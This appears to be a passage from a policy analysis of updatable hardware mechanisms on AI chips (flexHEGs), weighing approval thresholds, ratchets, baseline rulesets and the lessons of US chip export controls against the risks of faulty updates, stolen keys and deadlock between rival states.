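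Deadlock is more serious. Suppose three approvers each have a veto and one refuses to sign anything. All the devices would lock on 1 April and stay locked, so any approver could threaten this to win concessions. The threat would be especially dangerous if that approver had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the life of the current ruleset. If two of the three were enough, they could extend ruleset 12 to 1 July while negotiations continued. This favours any approver that is content with the current rules.

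Deciding how many signatures an extension should need is difficult. If one were enough, an approver could agree to the stricter ruleset 13, secretly extend ruleset 12 and keep using it in some of its own data centres. Devices there would have no way to detect that ruleset 13 existed. Requiring more signatures makes this cheating harder, but also makes it easier to block an extension that everyone else needs.

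| Signatures needed for an extension, with three approvers | Approvers needed to extend the old rules secretly | Approvers needed to let every device lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to one more than the number of approvers, so no threshold can solve both problems. Adding approvers helps with both. For example, with five approvers and a threshold of three, it would take three approvers to cheat and three to lock the devices.

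Some people might want the power to lock every device. Aarne and Petrie note that such a veto over all use of the chips would ensure that AI development went ahead only with the consent of every major party. They think the veto would be more workable if it applied only to chips for research and development, while the chips that run finished models kept working under simpler rules.

### Making secret approvals visible

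Aarne and Petrie suggest two other defences against a secret extension. Chips could remotely attest which ruleset they are running, although a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and move them to a hidden data centre. Alternatively, each approver could keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbered everything it signed and could not sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to later research. Such a device might also help an approver prove that it had not signed something, which they think would otherwise require evidence from every device that holds the key.

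Software distributors face a similar problem, called a freeze attack. According to *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017), the attacker keeps supplying an outdated version with known weaknesses in place of a security update. TUF's expiry dates protect against this, but *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that TUF assumes a single trusted repository. TUF also assumes that users want the latest version. In a secret extension, the attacker is the device's owner, who wants the old version and has a genuine signature for it.

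Transparency logs are a closer precedent. They are public records of signed releases that outsiders can monitor for entries that should not be there. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* describes CHAINIAC, a system in which independent witnesses accept a release only if enough of its developers have signed it.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes a system in which devices accept a signed statement only if many independent witnesses have also signed it. The witnesses confirm only that they have seen the statement, but this makes it public, so somebody who steals an authority's key can't use it in secret. If guarantee processors required these signatures for extensions, a state could still extend the old rules, but its rivals would soon find out. The signatures could come with the extension, so the data centre would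 not need an outside connection.

Researchers built a prototype of this system and reported encouraging speed at large scale. They designed it for internet authorities, so it offers little evidence about how the system would work among rival states. Witnesses under one government's control might agree to keep quiet, so the device would have to require witnesses from every bloc. A bloc could then block an extension by telling its witnesses not to sign, which brings back the original problem. The device could reduce this risk by requiring signatures from only a few of each bloc's many witnesses, which would include universities and companies that do not answer directly to a government.

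### Ratchets

Thresholds control who can change the rules but not what the new rules may contain. An owner might also want assurance that some changes will never happen, whoever signs them.

A ratchet lets rules change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie discuss one in which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to build it is to leave updates voluntary, since owners would normally install only the ones that benefit them. Owners would not have to fear a later rule that forced them to report to an authority. The approvers could still weaken the ratchet by combining a new restriction with a feature that owners badly wanted.

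A compulsory ratchet would require the device to compare the old and new rules. This is easy for a single number, such as a training limit that may rise but not fall. It is much harder for rulesets written as general programs, because Rice's theorem means that no procedure can always tell which of two rulesets is stricter.

Upward ratchets also prevent the approvers from tightening a limit that turns out to be too loose, or from adding a licence requirement later. If updates are voluntary, the approvers also can't make owners repair a security flaw, and an owner who benefits from the flaw has good reason not to repair it.

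Aarne and Petrie think such a ratchet would make most sense if the first ruleset were very strict. They imagine that a major incident has convinced governments that advanced AI is dangerous but left them unsure how dangerous. The first ruleset would ban all work above a moderate number of operations, and later ones would add exceptions for work known to be safe. The new chips would first be used in data centres that run approved models. Frontier research, paused after the incident, would gradually move to the new chips as the rules loosened.

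Voluntary updates could still add some new safeguards. For example, a later version might let chips run a powerful model without letting anyone copy it or remove its protections. Research chips could refuse to send advanced models to any device without that version, so owners who wanted the models would have to update. But a threshold set at the start would become less useful as developers learned to do more with fewer operations. Older chips without flexHEGs have the same problem.

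### A baseline that nobody can revoke

A baseline ruleset limits which permissions the approvers can take away. When the current ruleset expires, the device returns to this baseline, a simple set of permissions that no update can remove. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights and suggest that it could permit any work on a small cluster, as well as particular jobs that authorities have permanently approved as safe.

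The size of the cluster determines how much the baseline protects each side. At the H100's peak 8-bit rate, 64 accelerators would need about 25 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, 256 would need about six years, and 1,024 about a year and a half. A very small cluster would be little better for the owner than a complete lock, while a large one would let a patient owner ignore the rules. The device would also have to confirm that the cluster had only a slow connection to the outside, or an owner could join many small clusters into a large one.

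Permanently approving particular jobs is risky because people may discover that a model is dangerous only long after its release. A state that could approve jobs by itself could also exempt its own projects from the shared rules. If several states jointly approved the most popular models, most chips that only run models could always operate under the baseline, and owners would need a licence only for development work.

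A generous baseline would make other parts of the system less contentious. Owners would lose less at expiry, so there might be no need for extensions. States might also accept being outvoted if they could fall back on the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely. They also think early devices would have great difficulty supporting any baseline.

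The baseline must be right from the start because the approvers can't force owners to close a loophole in it later. An owner could exploit the loophole by letting the current ruleset expire. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside of any permanent fallback.

### Rules about future rules

The most ambitious limit would restrict what later rulesets can contain. A bottom layer of firmware that no update could replace would check each new ruleset and reject any that was forbidden, even if all the approvers had signed it. This was central to Davidad's original vision, in which no later rule could make devices report to an authority.

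Petrie and colleagues explain that this would require engineers to write all rulesets in a formal language, which has exact definitions that a machine can check. Engineers would then have to define ideas such as "phoning home", "backdoor" and "kill switch" in that language. The language must be general enough to express rules nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to prove what any given rule can do.

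Some prohibitions would be easy to check, such as a ban on lowering the training limit below 10²⁴ operations. A ban on reporting data to an outside party would be harder to check. A new ruleset might contain no instruction to send any data but require a weekly licence, which an authority would issue only to owners who had emailed their chips' locations. The bottom layer would detect only an ordinary licence check, because the reporting would happen outside the device. Banning all licences would close this gap but also remove one of the main ways to make updates compulsory.

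If devices lock when their ruleset expires, the approvers can switch them off by not approving a new one. A strict ban on kill switches would therefore also forbid compulsory updates, unless devices kept a usable baseline after their ruleset expired.

Fairness may be even harder to define. For example, Aarne and Petrie don't know how to precisely express a requirement that future rulesets must not favour or harm particular states. A limit on one type of memory could apply equally to every owner but affect only the country whose chips used it.

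Any mistake in the bottom layer would last as long as the hardware. A definition that was too narrow would let the approvers pass the kind of rule it was meant to prevent, while one that was too broad could block an urgent repair even if every approver supported it. Epoch AI's figures suggest that a generation of accelerators stays useful for the most advanced training for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches, so the mistake might affect owners and governments for longer than that.

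Separate thresholds offer a weaker limit that engineers could correct. Changing the list of forbidden rules could require signatures from all the approvers, while ordinary updates would need fewer. This would protect each approver from the others and let them fix a bad definition together. It would not protect a chip's owner if all the approvers agreed on a rule the owner feared. The approvers would also need a formal language for the list, so the problem of defining a backdoor would remain.

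## The argument that changeable rules beat fixed limits

A rule that nobody can change needs no signatures, cannot deadlock and leaves no room for secret extensions. Petrie and colleagues still prefer changeable rules, because they expect fixed ones to go out of date. With updates, they argue, states could deal with new problems as they appeared without negotiating a treaty for each one, and obsolete regulations would not pile up. Spelled out in full, the argument needs five premises:

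1. A technical limit chosen today will stop tracking the danger within a few years.
2. Chips stay in use for longer than that.
3. The people who set the rules can revise them well and in time.
4. A device with changeable rules can be about as secure as one with fixed rules.
5. Rivals can agree on the hardware before they agree on the rules.

The first two premises describe a problem, and the next two are claims that updates would solve it. The fifth matters only if states want to install the devices before deciding what the devices should enforce.

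### Four years of US chip limits

US export controls are the best record of how well technical limits on AI chips hold up over time. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of chips that met two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for the speed of their links to other chips. Regulators now measure processing speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The 2022 threshold was equivalent to a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and its H100 about 15,800.

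Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 to sell legally in China. They calculated as fast as the restricted chips on the number formats used in AI but had slower links. In October 2023, BIS dropped the test for links, citing recent technological developments among its reasons, according to its fact sheet. It also added a threshold for performance density, which is processing performance relative to chip area. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes both changes as a response to workarounds. Officials credited the density test with catching the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported, but both chips already exceeded the existing processing performance threshold of 4,800, so dropping the link test would have been enough. BIS left that threshold unchanged, as DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, noted at the time.

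Aarne and Petrie count the 2023 revision as a success because smuggling replaced legal workarounds. But the first version lasted only a year, and the chips sold under it kept working. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, 14 months after BIS restricted the chip.

The H800 is the closest real example of a fixed hardware limit on AI training. Its links ran at less than half the speed of the H100's. DeepSeek's engineers didn't need to break that limit because they designed their V3 model and its software around the slow links. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's final training run, while Meta used about 21 million in the 54 days of its Llama 3 run that it documented. By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed other openly available models, including Meta's. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, but that is unlikely to explain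 a sevenfold gap.

BIS kept changing its rules, and published a follow-up to revise and clarify the 2023 controls. In December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), it added eight entries to its control list and revised eight more, covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and related software. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025, amid protests from industry and allies, that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded most of it only on 19 November 2026.

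In January 2026 BIS also loosened its policy on sales to China by considering licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Those limits are roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Chips with a TPP above 4,800 still needed a licence, but licences became easier to get for chips below the new limits.

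The November 2026 rule also closed a gap, open since 2022, that let Chinese companies rent computing time on restricted chips in other countries. BIS (2026) gave this as its reason for acting. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have totalled about 32 million TPP.

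| Change | Months after the first rule | Had a technical limit stopped working? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023, new chip tests | 12 | Yes, Nvidia had designed chips around it |
| December 2024, memory and equipment | 26 | Partly, since BIS widened what it controlled |
| January 2025, AI Diffusion Rule | 27 | No, this was a new policy |
| May 2025, non-enforcement | 31 | No, a new government disagreed with it |
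| January 2026, H200 licences | 39 | No, the government wanted to allow sales |
| November 2026, remote access | 49 | Yes, buyers could rent instead of importing |

Half of these changes therefore had little to do with limits becoming outdated. The record supports premise 1 for limits that companies have a strong commercial reason to design around, but simply counting revisions would overstate how fast the technology makes limits obsolete.

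### Why limits on training runs age

The training limit of 10²⁶ operations used as an example throughout would be easier to enforce than most rules, but it would also become outdated. V3's final run used at most about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, even assuming every chip ran constantly at its peak 8-bit speed. As methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a fixed limit covers less of what it was meant to cover.

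Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements also help the developers with the most computing power, who stay ahead and can use their better models to build defences. They conclude that governing the moving frontier should be enough. This is a good argument for a moving limit but not for a fixed one, because nobody bound by a cap of 10²⁶ can get further ahead than the cap allows, while developers with small or unregulated clusters keep catching up.

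Reinforcement learning also complicates the limit. A model makes many attempts at a problem, and the developer strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, and the operation counter described earlier can miss the failed ones if another set of chips produced them. Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to a model they finished training long before, which makes it harder to decide where one training run ends and the next begins.

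A cap on training compute leaves out the computing used to run a model. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that the model did better both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each answer. A developer who has a model try each question a thousand times and keeps the best answer uses a thousand times as much computing on it, without adding to the training total. Updatable rules could later include a limit on running models, but a chip built with only a fixed training cap could not add one.

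By late 2026 the US federal government had withdrawn the executive order's reporting requirement and the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, both of which used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on model weights among the parts of the rule that BIS removed in November. Neither withdrawal was a response to reinforcement learning making the measure obsolete. The new threshold of 12 million TPP counts the capacity a customer can use, whether for training or for running models. This avoids one weakness of a training limit, but better algorithms still let a customer do more with the same capacity.

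It is clear how a training limit becomes outdated, but not how quickly. A single model shows that the number of operations is a rough guide to ability, but it is weak evidence of how soon 10²⁶ operations will stop being a useful limit.

### How long the chips last

Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that an older generation of accelerators drops out of frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation goes on sale, so a chip bought before that sale date stays in frontier work for longer than that. Even the shorter period, counted from October 2022, runs to June 2025, and in that time BIS wrote at least four further rules and abandoned one of them.

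The estimate uses only data on Nvidia's chips and assumes that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. If the stock doubled every year, a chip generation no longer on sale would shrink to 15% of the total after 2.7 years and 7% after 3.9. If the stock grew by 50% a year, reaching those shares would take 4.6 and 6.7 years. Petrie and Aarne expect slower growth to lengthen the estimate, and the case for updates is stronger the longer old chips stay useful.

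Chips that are too old for frontier training can still run models, so they matter for longer if more of a system's ability comes from computing at run time. Petrie and Aarne also note that companies plan a very large amount of data-centre construction between 2025 and 2030, and that later AI development may use the same hardware. IFP uses this to argue for building updatable devices now.

However, governments can also change the rules for existing chips by changing the law. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the owner starts using them to serve restricted customers. BIS imposed this requirement without changing the hardware. The fair comparison is therefore between a flexHEG and an ordinary chip under a changeable law. The law depends on what exporters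 know and on the records data centres keep about their customers, so it works best on companies that fear losing access to American technology. A flexHEG would help most when an owner is willing to ignore the law.

### Revising well and in time

BIS took 12 months to close the gap that allowed H800 exports and 49 months to deal with remote access. It left the AI Diffusion Rule formally in place for 18 months after announcing that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during that time which parts still applied.

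Updatable hardware would shorten only part of such a delay. Suppose regulators take 12 months to agree on a new limit and devices accept an update every three months. The new limit would apply everywhere within 15 months, compared with at least 44 to 59 months if regulators had to wait for new chips to displace the old ones. But 12 of those 15 months would be spent agreeing on the limit, which updatable hardware can't shorten.

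The ability to revise rules doesn't ensure that the revisions will be good. The January 2026 change followed an announcement by President Trump that the US would allow H200 sales in exchange for a 25% payment to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury and the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Morgan Lewis presents the change as a balance between promoting American technology and protecting national security. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from IST, a think tank that studies technology and security, found that reopening H200 sales while Congress discussed tighter limits on remote access sent mixed signals. A government may have sound reasons to trade some security for revenue or influence, but a state that had relied on the earlier policy for its own safety would still have been worse off.

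The US could do all this alone, but a flexHEG with several approvers would need their agreement to change its rules. That would stop one government from loosening a shared limit as part of a trade deal. It would also slow urgent changes, and each approver would have its own commercial interests. Revisions require technical work too. Petrie and colleagues concede that adapting the verification methods to new kinds of AI may be expensive and slow, and hope that AI programming tools will reduce the cost.

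The American record shows that a determined government can revise technical rules often, but it gives little reason to expect that several rival governments would revise them promptly and mainly for safety, as premise 3 requires.

### What fixed limits have in their favour

A fixed limit is simpler to check than changeable rules. Inspectors could take apart a sample of the chips once, confirm how the limit works, and rely on that result for as long as the enclosures stayed intact. If the rules can change, auditors have to re-examine the code after every update.

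Fixed limits also have no signing keys to steal. If changing the rules takes five of seven keys, a thief with five can rewrite the rules on every device in the world. A fixed limit on speed or on the number of connected chips doesn't need a clock or a licence, and a disagreement between approvers can't shut it down.

The main advantage of a fixed limit is that nobody can change it later. Buyers know what they are getting and need not fear that a future ruleset will make them report to a foreign government. Rivals know that no election or trade deal will lift the limit. By contrast, the US loosened its October 2023 policy 27 months later.

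Premise 1 is also a weaker objection to fixed limits than it looks. It implies that a fixed limit will fit the danger less and less well, not that it will become useless. A cap that ends up ten times too high still stops the very largest training runs. One that ends up too low prevents the owner from doing some legitimate work, but the certainty may still be worth that loss.

Defenders of updates can answer that they help security, because a flaw in a fixed rule remains until the chip is scrapped. IBM repaired the banking software on its 4758 card within three months of the attack's publication, which was possible only because the card accepted new software.

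A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Let *u* be the chance that someone finds a serious flaw in the fixed device and *w* the chance of one in the changeable device, which has more code. Let *v* be the chance that an attacker takes over the update system, *d* the time needed to repair a flaw and *r* the chip's remaining life. The expected time without protection is *u* × *r* for the fixed device and, at worst, *w* × *d* + *v* × *r* for the changeable one. The changeable device is therefore safer if

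*v* < *u* − *w* × *d* ÷ *r*.

Suppose repairs take three months, the chip has three years left and *w* is 20%. If the fixed device enforced an equally complicated ruleset, *u* would also be 20%, and updates would be worthwhile as long as the chance of losing control of the update system stayed below about 18%. If the fixed device enforced only a simple cap and *u* were 1%, it would be safer than an updatable device even if the update system could never fail. These percentages are invented, but the general pattern, that updates improve the security of complicated rules and reduce the security of very simple ones, doesn't depend on them.

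Premise 4 is therefore reasonable for a guarantee processor that counts operations across thousands of chips, but wrong for a simple limit on how fast chips can exchange data. Getting the security of a fixed limit requires accepting a crude rule, and crude rules are the easiest for engineers like DeepSeek's to work around.

### Agreeing on the hardware first

Premise 5 is attractive because states could start early. Negotiators who can't yet say which kinds of AI are dangerous might still agree to install devices that can enforce whatever rules they choose later. Aarne and Petrie argue that a framework already in place would let states respond quickly once the risks became clearer.

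Even hardware with changeable rules is not neutral, because before a factory can seal an enforcing device, somebody has to choose whose public keys go into it, how many signatures an update needs, what happens at expiry and whether owners keep a baseline. States that postpone setting the training limit still have to agree on who will set it, which may be harder than agreeing on the limit itself. A device avoids most of these choices only if it blocks nothing and lets its owner decide whether to accept updates.

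Updatable firmware spares governments some treaty negotiations, but they would still have to agree on which chips need a guarantee processor at all. That definition lies outside the device and will go out of date, like the US chip thresholds. Aarne and Petrie expect states to renegotiate it continuously. They also acknowledge that no signature requirement can stop a country with its own factories from making chips without the mechanism.

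Petrie and colleagues describe how the hardware might arrive before any treaty. Companies want to protect their models from theft, and export controls could push them to add security features, which governments might later adapt for agreements with rivals. Their main example of such a push, in April 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which set security requirements for certain foreign data centres from 2026. BIS has since removed those requirements and, according to Holland & Knight, the authorisation for approved data centres to which they applied.

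The rule that replaced it creates a smaller incentive. According to National Law Review, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. Operators who could prove how much computing each customer had used would find it easier to show that they were under the threshold, though the rule doesn't require a device that could do this.

Petrie and Aarne also seem to doubt the premise. Their design goals include adding the mechanism to existing accelerators at short notice, in case countries don't cooperate years ahead of a treaty.

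### Designs that mix the two

A designer can fix some rules and leave others open. The options differ in what a mistake in the fixed part would cost.

| Fixed part | What can change | What it protects | Cost of a mistake in the fixed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use small clusters freely | Rules for larger clusters | Owners, from a complete lock | A loophole for the life of the chip |
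| A ceiling that no update can raise | Any limit below the ceiling | Rivals, from a later deal to lift the limit | Safe work blocked, or a ceiling too high to matter |
| A limit that tightens on a set schedule | Nothing | Everyone, from stolen keys | A limit that tightens too fast or too slowly |
| A commitment for a set term | The next commitment | Rivals, until the term ends | An error that lasts one term |
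| The few rules that block work | The claims owners can prove | Owners, from new restrictions | Depends on the rules chosen |

The first row is the baseline ruleset discussed earlier, which gives owners a fixed floor under changeable rules. The second row applies the same idea to restrictions. If no update could ever permit a run above 10²⁷ operations, the approvers could still move the working limit between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as they learned more, and a thief who stole all their keys could raise it no higher than 10²⁷. The ceiling would needlessly block larger runs if methods for making larger models safe appeared within the life of the chips.

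A limit that falls on a preset schedule needs a trustworthy clock but no signatures. Suppose designers expect the operations needed for a given ability to halve every year, and set the limit to halve at the same rate. After 3.9 years, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have fallen to about 6.7 × 10²⁴. If the need had instead halved every eight months, the limit should have been about 1.7 × 10²⁴, so it would be about four times too high. A constant limit would be nearly 60 times too high. A schedule corrects only for progress that the designers foresaw, so a shift to run-time computing would make it ineffective.

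Fixed-term commitments handle unforeseen changes better. If each side bound its own chips to the same limit for a year at a time, no limit would be more than a year old, and during that year it would be as firm as a fixed one. No foreign government would hold a key to anyone's chips. The weakness, as with every arrangement that leaves the choice with the owner, is that the owner could refuse to renew.

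In the last row, the device would enforce one or two simple limits that nobody could change. Engineers could keep improving the software that backs up voluntary claims about training data, safety tests or run-time computing. Those claims are the part most likely to need revision, and updates to them can stay voluntary.

### Which premises hold

Premise 2 is the best supported, because chips far outlast the rules written for them and would still do so if Epoch AI's estimate were wrong by a year. Premise 1 is nearly as strong for limits on hardware, where the H800 shows that a limit can fail without anyone breaking it. For limits on training runs, the direction of change is clear but its speed is uncertain. Premise 4 holds for complicated rules but not for the simplest ones, and it assumes an update system that nobody has yet tested against a hostile state.

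Premises 3 and 5 rest largely on hope. The main evidence on revision comes from one government, which was late to act on two important gaps and loosened a limit in exchange for payment. The argument also needs agreement on hardware that enforces rules to come before agreement on who will write them, but the first requires the second. Together, the well-supported premises make a strong case against relying on a constant limit for the life of a chip. They don't show that a group of rival states should have the power to change everyone's rules, and the one-year commitments and voluntary claims would keep much of the benefit without giving them that power.

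## Risks that changeable rules create

Compulsory updates give someone the power to rewrite the rules on other people's chips, which one-year commitments and voluntary claims do not. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". The same update channel can also spread honest mistakes, shut down data centres when the approvers disagree, and undo the promises it was meant to protect.

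### Rules that grow after the sale

Suppose a cloud company buys 50,000 flexHEG chips under a ruleset that blocks only training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Two years later, five of seven approvers add a requirement that owners get a licence before running certain models for customers. The company never agreed to that, but its chips will lock when the old ruleset expires unless it installs the update. It has already paid for the chips, so it will probably install it.

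Manufacturers have used updates to restrict products that customers already owned. In April 2010, a Sony update removed the feature that let PlayStation 3 owners install another operating system. Owners who declined the update lost access to Sony's online service. In 2016, HP's firmware made some of its printers reject ink cartridges from other companies. Both companies later settled lawsuits from customers.

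In both cases, one company made the decision alone. Getting five governments to agree would be harder, which protects owners from the whims of a single government. But the signatures mainly protect whoever holds the keys, and most owners would not have a key.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that states commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security, and write protections against abuse into national law or even constitutions. They would also limit enforcement to specialised AI chips and exclude people's personal devices. The hardware limit looks more reliable than the legal commitment, because outsiders can check which products contain the mechanism, while governments can keep disputing what counts as a threat.

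Petrie and colleagues point out that a ruleset would generally be the same for everyone, whereas licences and location checks can target one owner. In a location check, the chip measures how long a signal takes to travel to a trusted "landmark" server and back, and restricts itself if the server is too far away. Whoever runs the landmarks could shrink the permitted area or ignore one customer's chips. Anonymous signals would hide which chip sent them, but the operator could refuse to answer them. Letting chips use the landmarks of several rival states would be a better defence.

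Aarne and Petrie's broadest reply is that governments would adopt such a system only if they thought AI was as dangerous as nuclear technology, and would then impose some form of oversight anyway. A flexHEG could make that oversight more private and divide control of it among several states. It is plausible that governments would impose oversight anyway, since the US has already extended its rules to chips installed abroad by changing the law. But an owner can often keep operating while challenging a law in court, whereas a chip would lock on its expiry date even if the court had not yet ruled.

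### One update for every device

A faulty update could shut down AI chips around the world. If the approvers sign a routine repair containing an error that stops the guarantee processor from starting, every device that installs it will block its own accelerator.

Something similar happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and six days later about 3% of the affected software was still offline. The file was genuine, and CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved it because of a fault in the tool.

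Other failures involved stolen keys or deceived signers. Two cryptocurrency thefts are the closest precedents for *k*-of-*n* approval, because both were from systems that required several signatures.

| Case | What went wrong | Scale | Would approval by 5 of 7 have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The company released a genuine but faulty file | 8.5 million devices | Only if the approvers had tested it separately |
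| SolarWinds, 2020 | Attackers altered network software before the company signed it | Up to 18,000 customers | Probably, if each approver had compiled the source code itself |
| MSI, 2023 | Criminals published the computer maker's private keys | Firmware-signing keys for 57 products | Yes, unless they had also stolen four other parties' keys |
| Ronin, 2022 | Thieves obtained five of nine keys | Over $600 million | It already needed five of nine |
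| Bybit, 2025 | Signers approved a transfer that their screens misrepresented | About $1.5 billion | It already needed several signers |

Thieves stole from the Ronin Network, which moved cryptocurrency for an online game, by using five of its nine keys. One company controlled four of those keys and still had access to a fifth that it no longer needed, so the thieves had to break into little more than one organisation. In the theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, the signers' keys stayed secret, but all the signers relied on the same compromised software to see what they were signing. The FBI attributed both thefts to North Korea, so the thefts also show what a state can do to a system that relies on several keyholders.

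Seven keys are much safer than one only if the approvers use different equipment, software and staff. If each approver had an independent 5% chance of losing control of its key while the chips were in use, the chance that at least five would lose control would be about six in a million. If all seven used the same signing equipment, a 1% chance of a serious flaw in it would be more than a thousand times as large. Testing also depends on independence. If five approvers each had an independent 50% chance of missing an error, all five would miss it about 3% of the time, but five who relied on the same faulty tool could miss it together.

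Recovery could be harder for flexHEGs than it was for CrowdStrike's customers, because a technician cannot open a sealed device to remove a bad file. One solution is to keep the previous firmware in the device and raise the stored minimum version only after the new release has run successfully for, say, a day. Until then, the device could return to the old version by itself. The owner could also deliberately return to the old rules during that day, but being able to recover is worth that risk.

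The approvers could also release each update to 1% of devices first. To stop any state from gaining an advantage by updating last, every state would have to contribute the same share of its chips to the trial. Such trials would conflict with very fast emergency updates. Davidad has suggested a pace of one update every ten minutes. At that pace, devices could have installed seven more updates in the time CrowdStrike took to withdraw its file.

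### When the approvers cannot agree

If a ruleset expires before the approvers agree on a new one, the chips lock. One approver might refuse to sign the next ruleset because of a dispute over sanctions or a war. This would also lock the flexHEG chips of a hospital or bank that runs approved models and does no frontier training.

A flexHEG ruleset that expired without a fallback would lapse if its renewal were blocked, as happened to a United Nations panel of experts. From 2009, the panel monitored compliance with the sanctions on North Korea, and the Security Council renewed its mandate every year. In March 2024, 13 of the council's 15 members voted for renewal, but Russia vetoed it and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions had no expiry date, so they remained legally in force.

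An expiry date can also cause trouble even when no one disagrees. In December 2018, a certificate expired in software made by Ericsson, and tens of millions of mobile customers in Britain lost their data service for most of a day.

Frequent renewals multiply the risk. Suppose that rulesets last three months and three approvers each have a 1% chance of refusing any given renewal. Over four years there would be 16 renewals, and the chance of at least one refusal would be

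1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 38%.

If two of the three approvers could extend the old ruleset, the chance of a shutdown would fall to about 0.5%. Both figures assume that approvers refuse independently. In a crisis, two approvers might well refuse together, so the 0.5% figure is less reliable.

Even a brief shutdown would be expensive. If a cluster had 100,000 accelerators that cost $40,000 each and lasted four years, its owner would lose about $2.7 million of hardware value for every day it was locked, not counting lost customers.

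If chips accepted a licence from any one of several major states, owners would be well protected against deadlock and against governments singling them out. But limits would be hard to enforce, because an owner cut off by one state could get a licence from a friendlier one.

### Promises that others can rewrite

Changeable rules can also fail when everyone follows the procedure. A state might agree not to stockpile unrestricted chips because its rivals' devices block training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If any five of seven approvers can change the limit, the state's safety depends on at least three of them refusing to raise it. If the state is an approver and every approver has a veto, it can keep the limit in place as long as it resists pressure to sign. A state that isn't an approver has to rely on the approvers' promises.

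A supposedly fixed rule can change if enough participants want to override it, as happened on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. Supporters had promoted these programs as impossible to alter. In 2016, someone exploited a flaw in an investment fund that ran as an Ethereum program and took about 3.6 million ether, the network's currency. About a month later, most of the network adopted new software that returned the money, which many people thought was fair.

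Ethereum had no list of approvers, and a minority who objected kept running the old version under the name Ethereum Classic. Owners of flexHEGs with expiring rulesets could not keep using the old rules. The approvers would also be a much smaller group, so they could coordinate more easily.

An owner's binding commitment is also weaker if the people who approve updates can replace the firmware that enforces it. For the commitment to stay credible, every new version would have to preserve it, and at least a small part of the device that updates cannot change would have to check that each version does so.

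A limit that states can later revise is still better than no limit, and states may accept one when they would refuse a permanent limit. It would also help if the device rejected any loosening of the rules until 90 days after the approvers had published it, which would give rivals time to respond. The device would need proof of the publication date, and because it can't always tell whether an update loosens the rules, the notice period might have to cover every update.

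### Unrepairable safeguards and removable ones

A baseline ruleset or an unchangeable core can contain a mistake that nobody can fix. For example, in April 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw that let owners of Nintendo's Switch console run unauthorised software. The flaw was in the permanent start-up code of the console's Nvidia chip. Nintendo could change the chip in new consoles, but it could not repair those already sold, which numbered almost 18 million by the end of March.

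The leak at MSI caused similar damage. According to the security company Binarly, it included keys for 116 products. These keys protect the first code that runs when a computer starts. The chips in those computers hold a permanent record of which key to trust, so no update could replace the leaked keys.

Updates cannot repair every flaw. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers flipped a single bit in a GPU's memory and cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Osborne calls this a flaw that no software patch can fix. If the accelerator or the enclosure had such a flaw, a flexHEG with changeable rules would be no easier to repair than one with fixed rules.

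But if a manufacturer can repair a safeguard, somebody can also order it to remove that safeguard. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write special firmware that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Only Apple could sign firmware that the phone would accept. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after it found another way in. A single court might be able to compel enough approvers to sign if seven were in one country, but it could not if the approvers were spread across several countries.

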